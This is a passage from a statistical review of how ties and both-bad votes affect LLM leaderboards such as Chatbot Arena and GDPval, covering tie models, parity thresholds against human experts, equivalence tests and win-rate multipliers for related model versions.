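Ten factors roughly halve the error on held-out data, so tie rates differ between pairs in ways that the gap in scores can't explain. Twenty factors reduce the error further on the data used for fitting, but they predict held-out ties about as badly as a single parameter does. Ameli and colleagues recognise this as overfitting, yet they illustrate their rankings with a 20-factor version.

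They also describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude. For individual pairs, the table shows an improvement of about sixfold on the fitted data and twofold at best on held-out data. The larger figure seems to come from comparing each model's total number of ties across all opponents, which a formula with many parameters per model can fit more easily.

Going from one tie parameter to 20 factors improved Rao-Kupper's fit to the totals for pairs, but it barely improved the predictions of individual votes, even on the fitted data. The average negative log-likelihood per vote, which is lower when a formula gives more probability to the actual outcome, fell only from 1.0095 to 1.0050.

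### Why a better fit barely changed the ranking

Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 versions of the formulas, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. The lowest correlation between any two was 0.96, which means they disagreed on the order of 2% of pairs, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs among 129 models. The top ranks were stable, and most of the changes were further down. The largest differences came from another extension, which allows the random variation in votes to differ between pairs, and the tie parameters mattered less.

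We should expect this from the formulas. A pair's tie parameter is the same for both of its members, so it can't favour either one. Under Davidson, it doesn't even affect the odds between a win and a loss. If every pair had its own tie parameter, those parameters would account for all the ties, and the Davidson scores and ranking would be exactly those from dropping the ties, the crudest treatment.

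The half-win rule can change the order, but only if tie rates differ enough between pairs. If they were all equal, it would shrink all the small gaps in the same proportion. Take two invented models, Fir and Gorse, which have each faced only a third model, Hazel:

| | Fir against Hazel | Gorse against Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, losses, ties | 560, 440, 0 | 300, 200, 500 |
| Lead over Hazel, ties dropped | 42 points | 70 points |
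| Lead, half-win rule | 42 points | 35 points |
| Lead, Rao-Kupper with a threshold for each pair | 42 points | 47 points |

Gorse ranks first if the analyst drops the ties, and Fir ranks first if the analyst splits them. Which treatment is better depends on why raters called the 500 ties. If Gorse and Hazel are nearly equal, the half-win rule correctly keeps Gorse out of first place. If the prompts were trivial, the 300 wins and 200 losses are better evidence. The tie rates here are extreme, though rates could differ widely if, for example, Gorse were a near-copy of Hazel. Arena's data evidently contain few such cases among the leading models.

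### Whether a tie means that two models are equal

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that ties mostly reflect the prompt. If a question is easy enough, both models will answer it well, even if one is much better overall. Under Elo, a model that is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 0.76, so a tie lowers its rating by 0.26 times K, about 8 points at K = 32, and raises its opponent's by the same amount. That change is unjustified if any model could have answered the question.

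To test this, they ran four rating systems with and without the updates for ties: Elo, Glicko-2 (a later version of Glicko), a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after each vote, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for matching players on Xbox Live. They used three sets of Arena votes:

- about 106,000 votes on 55 text models
- 24,000 votes on 13 models that search the web
- 30,000 votes on 17 models that interpret images.

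Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were what the study calls draws. The researchers went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They still counted draws when scoring the predictions. The systems predicted a draw when the two models' expected scores were close enough.

Skipping the updates for draws raised accuracy, in relative terms, by an average of 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Bradley-Terry on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. As a control, Tang and colleagues skipped the same number of updates at random, which made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come just from updating less often. They also varied how close the expected scores had to be to count as a predicted draw, and skipping the updates gave a better trade-off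 between predicting draws and predicting winners throughout.

The small but consistent gains are evidence against treating every draw as a sign that the two models are equal. They don't show that Arena's published ranking would improve, because all four systems update their ratings one vote at a time. Arena fits all the votes together, so misleading draws don't have extra influence on its latest scores when they come in a run.

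The evidence about prompts is weaker. Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the votes on text models and had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts with a subjectivity of 0, which usually have one correct answer. If 35% of all votes are draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be draws. Highly subjective prompts produced somewhat fewer draws, and the other ratings made no significant difference. These results all depend on one language model's labels, and Tang and colleagues don't report checking them against human ratings.

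Tang and colleagues also compared the draw rate with the gap between the two models' ratings across all 106,000 votes. The draw rate barely changed with the gap, except that draws were noticeably rarer in the 10% of votes with the largest gaps, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96. They conclude that draws have little to do with how close two models are.

### A study that found the opposite

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* also uses Arena votes, but in its data ties were more common between closely matched models (correlation −0.575). The median tie rate was 11.4% among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Of these pairs, those where the better model won at most 60% of decisive votes had a median tie rate of 21.1%.

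Chance is an unlikely explanation. The study's main analysis has 34 pairs of this kind, and if they were independent, a correlation of −0.575 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.76 to −0.29. The number of pairs in the tie analysis is less certain, because its margins don't match those in the main analysis. The 10th percentile of the margins is 0.133 in the tie analysis and 0.082 in the main analysis.

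The filter is also an unlikely explanation, because it requires only modestly more votes for pairs with more ties. To reach 200 decisive votes, a pair needs about 226 votes in total at a tie rate of 11.4% and about 253 at 21.1%.

Two other differences between the studies look more important. The studies probably count different votes as ties, and they give different weight to pairs of models that are far apart.

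### How many "ties" are both-bad votes

In Arena's data, both-bad votes have the label "tie (bothbad)", as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) shows in describing an early public release. An analyst who searches for labels containing "tie" will therefore collect both-bad votes along with ordinary ties.

Both-bad votes are common. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% of the roughly 1.8 million votes were ties and 17.0% were both-bad votes, including votes on models that changed. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining human votes with those of LLM judges, used a sample of 7,738 Arena votes, of which 5,430 had a winner, 814 were ties and 1,494 were both-bad votes.

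| | Decisive votes | Ties | Both-bad votes | Ties and both-bad votes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 64.3% | 18.7% | 17.0% | 35.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | 70.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 29.8% |

These counts help to interpret tie rates from studies that don't specify which votes count as ties. *TODO* (2024), which presents a method for training models on preferences with ties, reports that 29.4% of the votes in an early Arena release were tied. This share almost matches the combined figure from Cai and colleagues, so about two-thirds of those ties may be votes that both answers were bad.

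The same reasoning suggests that Tang and colleagues' draws, at 30% to 40% of votes, include both-bad votes. The median of 11.4% in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* seems to exclude them. Ameli and colleagues' 20.4% also seems to exclude them, because leaving out the both-bad votes in Chen and colleagues' data, which cover much the same period, would give a tie rate of 22.5%. These inferences are uncertain because tie rates vary between samples, but the differences are large.

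Combining ties with both-bad votes could hide a link between ties and how close two models are. A both-bad vote depends on how good the answers are, not on how far apart they are, so two weak models and two strong models can be equally close and still receive very different shares of both-bad votes. In Chen and colleagues' data, as both-bad votes became more common for the same pairs of models, the share of decisive votes fell while the share of ties stayed the same, which suggests that voters don't use the two buttons interchangeably.

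Counting ties and both-bad votes together could also affect the results on difficulty. Easy prompts should produce more ties and hard prompts more both-bad votes, so the two trends could cancel out over most of the scale. That would fit Tang and colleagues' finding that only the easiest prompts stood out. Some of the gain from skipping draws might also come from no longer treating a vote against both answers as evidence that the models are equal.

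### Close pairs dominate the votes

The studies also weight pairs of models differently. Tang and colleagues analyse individual votes, so a pair with 2,000 votes has ten times the influence of a pair with 200, whereas *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough* counts each pair once. Arena favours closely matched pairs, as Chiang and colleagues explain, so an analysis of votes draws largely on those pairs.

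Over such a narrow range, even a formula that links ties to closeness predicts little change. With the running example's parameters, Rao-Kupper predicts a tie rate of 26.1% for equal models and 24.2% for models 100 points apart. The ratio of these rates, 0.93, is within the range Tang and colleagues found for their largest gaps. In the other study, half the pairs had a margin of at least 0.32, equivalent to about 265 points. Both formulas predict a clear fall in ties over that distance.

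The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Raters may call more ties both when models are close and when prompts are easy, and a sample of mostly close pairs would mainly show the second effect. Tang and colleagues group the gaps between models by percentile without giving their size in points, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from having mostly close pairs in the sample. Repeating their analysis with both-bad votes separated from ties and the gaps given in points would help settle this.

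### What to do with both-bad votes

Analysts have handled these votes in at least three ways. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) excludes them from Arena's public set of 140,000 votes, which leaves 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties. Neuhof and Benjamini counted them as ties when they calculated rank intervals from the same set. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* keeps them as a fourth outcome, separate from a win, a loss and a tie.

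To see the effect on a score, suppose the raters in the running example had cast 200 both-bad votes in addition to their 1,000 other votes. Both-bad votes would then make up 16.7% of the total, close to their share in Chen and colleagues' data.

| Treatment | A's lead, both-bad votes excluded | A's lead, both-bad votes counted as ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 28.2 points | 28.2 points |
| Half-win rule | 20.9 points | 17.4 points |
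| Rao-Kupper, original or factored | 22.4 points | 20.4 points |
| Davidson, original or factored | 28.2 points | 28.2 points |

A is ahead in every case, but under the half-win rule its lead depends partly on how strict the raters are. Chen and colleagues found 14 pairs of unchanged models that people compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share of both-bad votes on those pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If one model in such a pair always wins 60% of the decisive votes and ties stay at 18.7%, counting both-bad votes as half a win for each side shrinks its lead from 46 points to 40. Excluding them shrinks the lead less, from 55 points to 53. It still shrinks because ties become a slightly larger share of the remaining votes.

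## GDPval's count of wins or ties against human experts

On Arena's data, the treatment of ties hardly changed which models ranked highest. Ties matter more when every model faces the same opponent and readers look at whether a model's score is above 50%. OpenAI presents results this way for GDPval, a 2025 benchmark that compares models with human professionals. GDPval's headline score counts every tie in the model's favour.

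### How experts grade the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The results come from an open set of 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

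The graders are other experts in the same occupation. They see the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then rank the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

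The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. It lost the other 52.4%, so it was behind the experts however one counts the ties. Later models won or tied more than 50%, and whether they are ahead of the experts can depend on how one counts the ties.

### Wins, ties and losses shown separately

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the share of clear wins and the share of wins or ties for three models. The other columns can be calculated from these two shares.

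| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Half-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Graders judged GPT-5.2 Thinking's work better than the expert's in 49.8% of comparisons and at least as good in 70.9%. Unlike either percentage, the half-win rate shows whether the model equals the experts on average, because it counts each tie as half a win and so is 50% exactly when wins and losses are equal.

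The wins-or-ties rate is 100% minus the loss rate, so a model that usually wins can score the same as one that usually ties. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3.2 points on wins or ties, but by 10.2 points on wins alone.

The measure also rises when graders call more ties. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking it rose by 32.1 percentage points, of which 17.8 came from ties. The increase in ties is hard to explain by the models' quality alone. On the decisive votes, GPT-5 was about 95 Elo points behind the experts and GPT-5.2 Thinking about 93 points ahead. Because these gaps are nearly equal in size, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas with a single tie parameter predict nearly the same tie rate for both models, but the actual rates were 3.3% for GPT-5 and 21.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The graders or their instructions may have changed between the two evaluations,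 or the newer model's work may have been harder to tell apart from an expert's.

OpenAI also lists "no ties" scores of 37.1% for GPT-5, 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 67.6% for GPT-5.2 Pro. It doesn't say how it obtained them. Dropping the ties would give higher scores for the last two models, 63.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 69.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro. The listed scores are all within 0.7 points of the half-win rates. If they come from graders who had to choose a winner, the would-be ties split almost evenly between model and expert, as the half-win rule assumes.

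### Why 50% is not the parity line

In a 2026 poster on *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues report that several models now score above "the 50% parity line" on wins and ties. But two identical competitors would both score above 50% on this measure. If they tie 30% of the time, each wins half of the remaining 70%, so each wins or ties 35% + 30% = 65% of comparisons. For a tie rate *t*, the score at parity is

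$$\frac{1 - t}{2} + t = \frac{1 + t}{2}.$$

A model that wins as often as it loses would score 51.7% on wins or ties at GPT-5's tie rate, and 60.6% at GPT-5.2 Thinking's. GPT-5.2 Thinking is still clearly above that second level, by 10.3 points, which is half the 20.7-point difference between its win and loss rates.

For many models, OpenAI's headline comparisons give only the combined figure for wins and ties. Fortune (2025) reported 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the other scores below are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). We can still calculate how many ties would put each model below 50% if ties were counted differently.

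| Model | Wins or ties | Wins alone fall below 50% if ties exceed | Half-win rate falls below 50% if ties exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.3% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.6% | 9.6% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 17.3% | 34.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 34.9% | 69.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more comparisons with the experts than they won if graders gave them ties as often as they did GPT-5.2 Thinking, but won more than they lost if their tie rate matched GPT-5's. The published percentages don't show which is true. GPT-5.5 is ahead at any plausible tie rate when each tie counts as half a win.

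### Testing whether a model is as good as an expert

A non-significant result doesn't show that two competitors are equal, because the study may have had too few votes to detect a difference. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority test to check whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one, and an equivalence test to check whether the difference is small in both directions. Both tests need a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, which researchers have to set before they see the results.

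Applied to the win difference *D*, with standard error SE, the non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the model is worse by at least δ. It rejects that assumption if

$$\frac{D + \delta}{SE} > 1.96,$$

which is the same as requiring the whole 95% interval for *D* to lie above −δ. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction:

$$\frac{D + \delta}{SE} > 1.645 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\delta - D}{SE} > 1.645.$$

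A model passes both when its 90% interval lies entirely between −δ and δ.

Suppose an invented model, Juniper, wins 34% of 1,980 comparisons with experts, ties 30% and loses 36%. Its win difference is −2 points. Scoring each comparison as 1, 0 or −1 for a win, tie or loss gives a standard deviation of √(0.70 − 0.02²) = 0.836. If all the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 0.836/√1,980, or 1.9 points. But they aren't independent, because each task has nine comparisons. A correlation of 0.25 between comparisons on the same task would triple the variance and raise the standard error to 3.3 points.

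With a margin of 10 points, the first ratio is (−2 + 10)/3.3, or about 2.5, and the second is (10 + 2)/3.3, or about 3.7. Juniper passes both tests. Two more invented models have the same score on wins or ties but get different verdicts:

| Model | Wins, ties, losses | Wins or ties | Win difference (95% interval) | Verdict with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 34%, 30%, 36% | 64% | −2 (−8.4 to 4.4) | Non-inferior and equivalent |
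| Larch | 20%, 44%, 36% | 64% | −16 (−21.6 to −10.4) | Worse by more than the margin |
| Maple | 54%, 10%, 36% | 64% | +18 (10.9 to 25.1) | Better |

With a margin of 5 points, Juniper would fail both tests. An analyst who had already seen its interval could choose a margin of 9 and claim that the model matched the experts, so analysts have to set the margin before they see the interval.

Careless grading makes these tests easier to pass. If graders called ties when they were in a hurry, the win difference would shrink towards zero and a weak model could seem equivalent to an expert. A study therefore needs evidence that its graders notice poor work. GDPval provides some, because GPT-4o scored only 12.5% with the same kind of grading.

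GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%, so comparing it with the experts doesn't require a margin. Even if the nine comparisons on each task carried no more information than one, the interval for this 20.7-point difference across 220 tasks would run from about 9 to 32 points. OpenAI's statement that the model performs "at or above a human expert level" therefore holds on average for these tasks, though the 70.9% rate of wins or ties would not have been enough to show this on its own.

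### When a buyer only needs an adequate substitute

Counting ties as successes is reasonable because a buyer who finds the model's work and the professional's equally good will take the cheaper one. The open tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages, and a model can produce a deliverable for a small fraction of that.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the savings when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

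$$M + R + (1 - w)H,$$

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the review time (109 minutes on average), *H* is the professional's time and *w* is the model's success rate. They define *w* as how often graders rated the model's work better, but the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is much closer to its share of wins or ties (38.8%) than to its share of wins (35.5%).

Whether ties count as successes hardly matters for GPT-5, which had few ties, but it matters a lot for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI says the model works more than 11 times as fast as a professional, or about 37 minutes per task. If the other averages still apply, the expected time is 263 minutes when ties count as successes, a saving of 141 minutes, and 349 minutes when only wins do, a saving of 55. Counting ties makes more sense here, because few professionals would redo work as good as their own.

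In this calculation, the model saves time whenever *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*, so 50% again has no special meaning. The threshold is about 28% for GPT-5 and 36% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

Counting only wins or ties may even be too strict for this buyer, because a deliverable can lose and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", roughly half were "acceptable but subpar", and in the other 23% the rater thought the model's work was better than the human expert's. If the sample was typical, only about 18% of all GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use, although it lost 61% of its comparisons.

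That estimate assumes every deliverable that won or tied was usable, but an unusable one could still win or tie if the professional's version was also poor. It also treats all failures alike. About 3% of the rated losses were catastrophic, for example because the model insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis, and one such failure could cost more than many successes save. A buyer who wants to know whether the work is adequate would learn more by asking experts whether they would accept it.

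### A clinical study that chose its measure in advance

Feng and colleagues had physicians compare OpenEvidence with three general-purpose models. Before the analysis, they chose the win difference as their measure and decided to test whether it was zero for each system, so they could not pick a more flattering tie rule after seeing the votes.

Applied to the same votes, GDPval's measure would have put GPT-5.5 above parity with OpenEvidence on accuracy. GPT-5.5 won or tied 55.0% of the time, although it lost about three times as often as it won. In the study's own analysis, GPT-5.5's win difference against the other systems was −21.1 points, with an interval from −29.1 to −13.3.

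The study is less conclusive about systems that seem equal. On accuracy, physicians preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro in 28.5% of its comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude in 26.4%. Feng and colleagues describe this as near parity, and both models would score above 70% on wins or ties. But they didn't report an equivalence test. The widths of the reported intervals suggest about 150 comparisons, which would put the 90% interval for Gemini's win difference at roughly −8 to 12 points, so the models would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. The models may well be equal, but showing this would take more comparisons.

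### Later uses of the GDPval tasks

Some organisations that use GDPval have moved away from wins or ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the win rate from GDPval's public leaderboard by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives models Elo ratings with intervals. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, the top three models are within 10 points of each other, with margins of about 26 points each. These ratings avoid the parity line problem, but they don't show whether any model matches a professional.

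In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) build on the original definition to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy on the 220 open tasks. An output that wins or ties is credited with the full value of the task, which is the expert's time multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, and an output that loses is credited with nothing. By this measure GLM 5.2, the best of the five models they tested, produced $74.19 of value per task.

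Zeinali and colleagues call the rule conservative because even a useful output earns nothing if it loses, and the ratings of GPT-5's losses support that point. But the rule also makes the dollar figures depend on how readily the judge calls a tie. Changing a loss to a tie on a $400 task adds $400 of output, as much as changing it to a win would.

The judge here is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 32 of GLM 5.2's comparisons, its verdict on whether GLM 5.2 had won or tied matched the human experts' verdict 23 times. The agreement rate was therefore 72%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 84%.

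The choice of human opponent also had a large effect. Zeinali and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 won or tied about half as often against experts who had used AI as against experts who had not. Its net value per unit of energy fell by 70%, partly because it succeeded less often and because each success was worth less, since the assisted experts had spent about 23% less time on the work.

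## A new version against the old one: where a single score misstates the odds

A lab that releases a new version of a model wants to know how often people will prefer it to the old one. It can collect votes between the two, or estimate this from their leaderboard scores, which come mostly from votes against other models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that in 1.8 million Arena votes, comparisons between versions of one model were more lopsided than the models' Bradley-Terry scores predict.

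### The product rule

Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences between scores, so they add up along a chain of models:

$$\text{log-odds}(A \text{ beats } C) = \text{log-odds}(A \text{ beats } B) + \text{log-odds}(B \text{ beats } C)$$

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so Bakshi and colleagues call this the product rule. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 2 (60%) and B beats C at 2 to 1 (67%), then A must beat C at 3 to 1 (75%).

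This requires more than a consistent order. If A beat C 65% or 90% of the time, the order would still be A, B, C, but no three scores would fit all the win rates. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) draw the same distinction for Elo ratings in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that one score per model can reproduce a set of win rates only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons add up to zero. In 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 32 models, no set of scores can represent 4.2% of the squared variation in log-odds. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.5%, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. Arena's votes therefore break the product rule, though not by much, and this test doesn't show which pairs are responsible.

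### Why near-copies might break it

Since 1960, when Gérard Debreu gave the example of two recordings of the same piece of music, choice theorists have doubted that single scores can predict choices involving similar options. A listener who dislikes the piece dislikes both recordings, so the choice between them depends on the few details in which they differ. Similarly, if two versions of a chatbot both use bulleted lists, a rater who hates lists will mark both down. This can't affect a vote between the two versions, but it would affect a vote between either version and a model that writes in paragraphs.

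To put this in numbers, suppose that an answer's appeal is its model's score plus a random part that depends on the prompt and the rater. If the random parts have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If two models' scores each have standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.41σ when the scores are uncorrelated and 1.03σ when their correlation is 0.47. With that correlation, the same gap in average scores is 1.37 times as large relative to the noise, so the better model wins more often.

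The opposite effect is also plausible, because raters may overlook small differences between similar answers. Xing theorizes that raters have limited attention. Bakshi and colleagues interpret this theory as predicting votes closer to 50–50 for pairs that are hard to tell apart.

To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues add a multiplier *k* to the score gap:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k\,(s_A - s_B)$$

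The multiplier *k* is 1 for unrelated models. A *k* of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For given scores, *k* changes the better model's predicted win rate but not which model is better.

A separate multiplier for every pair could explain almost any set of votes. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) also show that pairwise choices aren't enough to identify how the random parts of different options are correlated, although choices of the best of three are. Bakshi and colleagues therefore used public names and model cards to classify the pairs before looking at any votes, and fitted one multiplier for each kind of relationship. Ameli and colleagues' extension, which lets random variation differ between pairs, could represent the same effect but doesn't use information about model families.

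### How large the multipliers are

For their main analysis, Bakshi and colleagues dropped ties and kept only model pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, which left 1.14 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They repeated the analysis on Arena's public set of about 140,000 votes from 2025.

| Relationship | Example | Pairs, 2024 data | Multiplier, 2024 data | Multiplier, 2025 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
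| Versions of one model | GPT-4, March and June 2023 | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Sizes of one generation | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Same lab, different generation | Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

The 2024 intervals come from resampling whole model families, since pairs from one family are not independent. They are wide for versions because the 17 pairs come from only 12 families. The 2025 results are in the same direction but are much weaker evidence. The interval for versions includes 1, and the other two barely exclude it or touch it. But taken together, the three 2025 multipliers differ from 1 (p = 0.008 after allowing for extra variation in the votes).

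Arena's schedule does not seem to explain the effect, even though the site shows new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. Giving every model a separate score for each week left the multiplier for versions at 1.36, and dropping each model's first four weeks raised it to 1.64. Unrelated models that launched within 14 days of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

The answers also support the explanation. In both datasets, votes were more lopsided between models whose answers had similar wording and formatting. Similarity of meaning was a weaker predictor. Once the analysis included wording, family labels added almost nothing in the 2025 data but still added something in the 2024 data. Arena's votes can't show whether the cause is that raters compare similar answers on their differences or that they simply disagree about qualities that related models share.

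### Llama 3: 64.7% or 60.3%

Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. Their results against the same other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%.

To get the indirect figure, Bakshi and colleagues subtract the 8B model's log-odds of beating each shared opponent from the 70B model's, then average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If the 70B model beat some opponent 70% of the time and the 8B model beat it 60.6% of the time, the difference for that opponent would be 0.847 − 0.429 = 0.418, which corresponds to a 60.3% chance that the 70B model beats the 8B.

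| Source of the estimate | 70B's win rate | Log-odds | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct votes | 64.7% | 0.606 | 105 |
| Shared opponents | 60.3% | 0.418 | 73 |

Sampling error in the direct win rate is about 1.1 points either way, so it can't explain a difference of 4.4 points. The direct log-odds are 1.45 times the indirect ones, a larger ratio than is typical for two sizes of a model. Multiplying the indirect log-odds by the average multiplier of 1.26 would give a win rate of 62.9%, closing a little over half the gap.

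The same check on all pairs with at least three shared opponents doesn't depend on fitting scores and multipliers together. Direct log-odds were 1.28 times the indirect log-odds for two versions of a model, 1.23 for two sizes, 1.10 for models from the same lab, and 0.99 for unrelated models.

### How ties change the multiplier

The multiplier for versions depends heavily on the treatment of ties:

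| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Half-win rule | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

Related models also tie more often. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions and 43% between sizes, against 35% between unrelated models. These figures almost certainly include both-bad votes, since plain ties and both-bad votes together made up 35.7% of Chen and colleagues' similar log. Some of the extra "ties" may therefore be cases where two versions made the same mistake. Both-bad votes also seem to explain the low multiplier of 1.21 under Davidson's model, since it is 1.43 with plain ties only.

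The higher tie rate explains nearly all of the drop under the half-win rule, which shrinks small leads in proportion to the share of decisive votes. That share is 56% for versions and 65% for unrelated models. Multiplying 1.37 by 56/65 gives 1.18, and the same calculation for sizes gives 1.10. Both are close to the fitted values.

The two effects partly cancel, because the new version wins a larger share of decisive votes but fewer votes are decisive. Suppose the scores predict that it will win 55% of decisive votes against the old version. At the tie rate for unrelated models, its win difference over 1,000 votes would be 6.5 percentage points. With a multiplier of 1.37 and 44% ties, it would win about 57% of 560 decisive votes, and its win difference would be 7.6 points.

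### Leaderboard order and new releases

Breaking the product rule can, in principle, change a ranking. In an example adapted from Xing, raters cast 100 decisive votes on each pair of three models. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B and C are near-copies, but B beats C by 88 to 12. B has 128 wins in total and A has 120. When every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by total wins, so it puts B first even though A beat both other models.

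Family relationships between models hardly matter on Arena, where about 89% of the votes in the 2024 data compared unrelated models. Correcting for these relationships changed a model's score by 2.2 Elo points on average and by no more than 8. No two versions or sizes of the same model swapped places in the ranking.

The correction's value for predicting new results is less certain. When Bakshi and colleagues fitted ordinary scores to part of the 2024 votes and predicted the rest, the predicted log-odds between related models were about 9% too close to even. That is much less than 37%, partly because most related pairs share only a lab. Adding the multipliers reduced the error to about 4%.

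They then used the multipliers from the 2024 data, unchanged, to predict 2025 votes between related models. The average log-likelihood per decisive vote improved by only 0.00014, with an interval from −0.0029 to 0.0017, so the test was inconclusive. Across this and similar tests on newly released models, the multipliers made the predicted odds somewhat too lopsided. A lab that multiplies its new model's lead by 1.37 therefore can't treat the result as a measurement.

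Direct votes avoid the problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated decisive votes for 66 pairs of versions or sizes and measured the typical error in the new model's estimated win rate against the old one:

| Votes for the new model | Against other models, ordinary scores | Against other models, correct multiplier known | Directly against the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 points | 6.4 points | 4.8 points |
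| 300 | 3.9 points | 3.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |

With ordinary scores, about 2.5 points of error remain no matter how many votes the lab collects. The simulation assumes the 2024 multipliers are correct, so the size of this error is uncertain. But a direct win rate doesn't rely on the product rule.

### Two tunings of one base model

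Alignment studies often tune one base model in several ways and compare each result with a fixed third model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks with LLM judges, work this way. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) lists papers that use such comparisons, including those that introduced several well-known tuning methods. One of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some studies also compare the tuned models directly with each other. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives win rates against GPT-4 in the main text and win rates between its tuned models in an appendix.

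Some evidence suggests that the multipliers apply to such models. Bakshi and colleagues analysed human votes from MultiPref, a dataset with randomised pairings, in which two pairs of models shared Llama 2 as a base. The multiplier was 1.18, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.41. In a separate experiment with four LLM judges, the multipliers for versions ranged from 1.15 to 1.49, but the experiment included only two pairs of versions. For different model sizes, two of the four judges showed no such effect.

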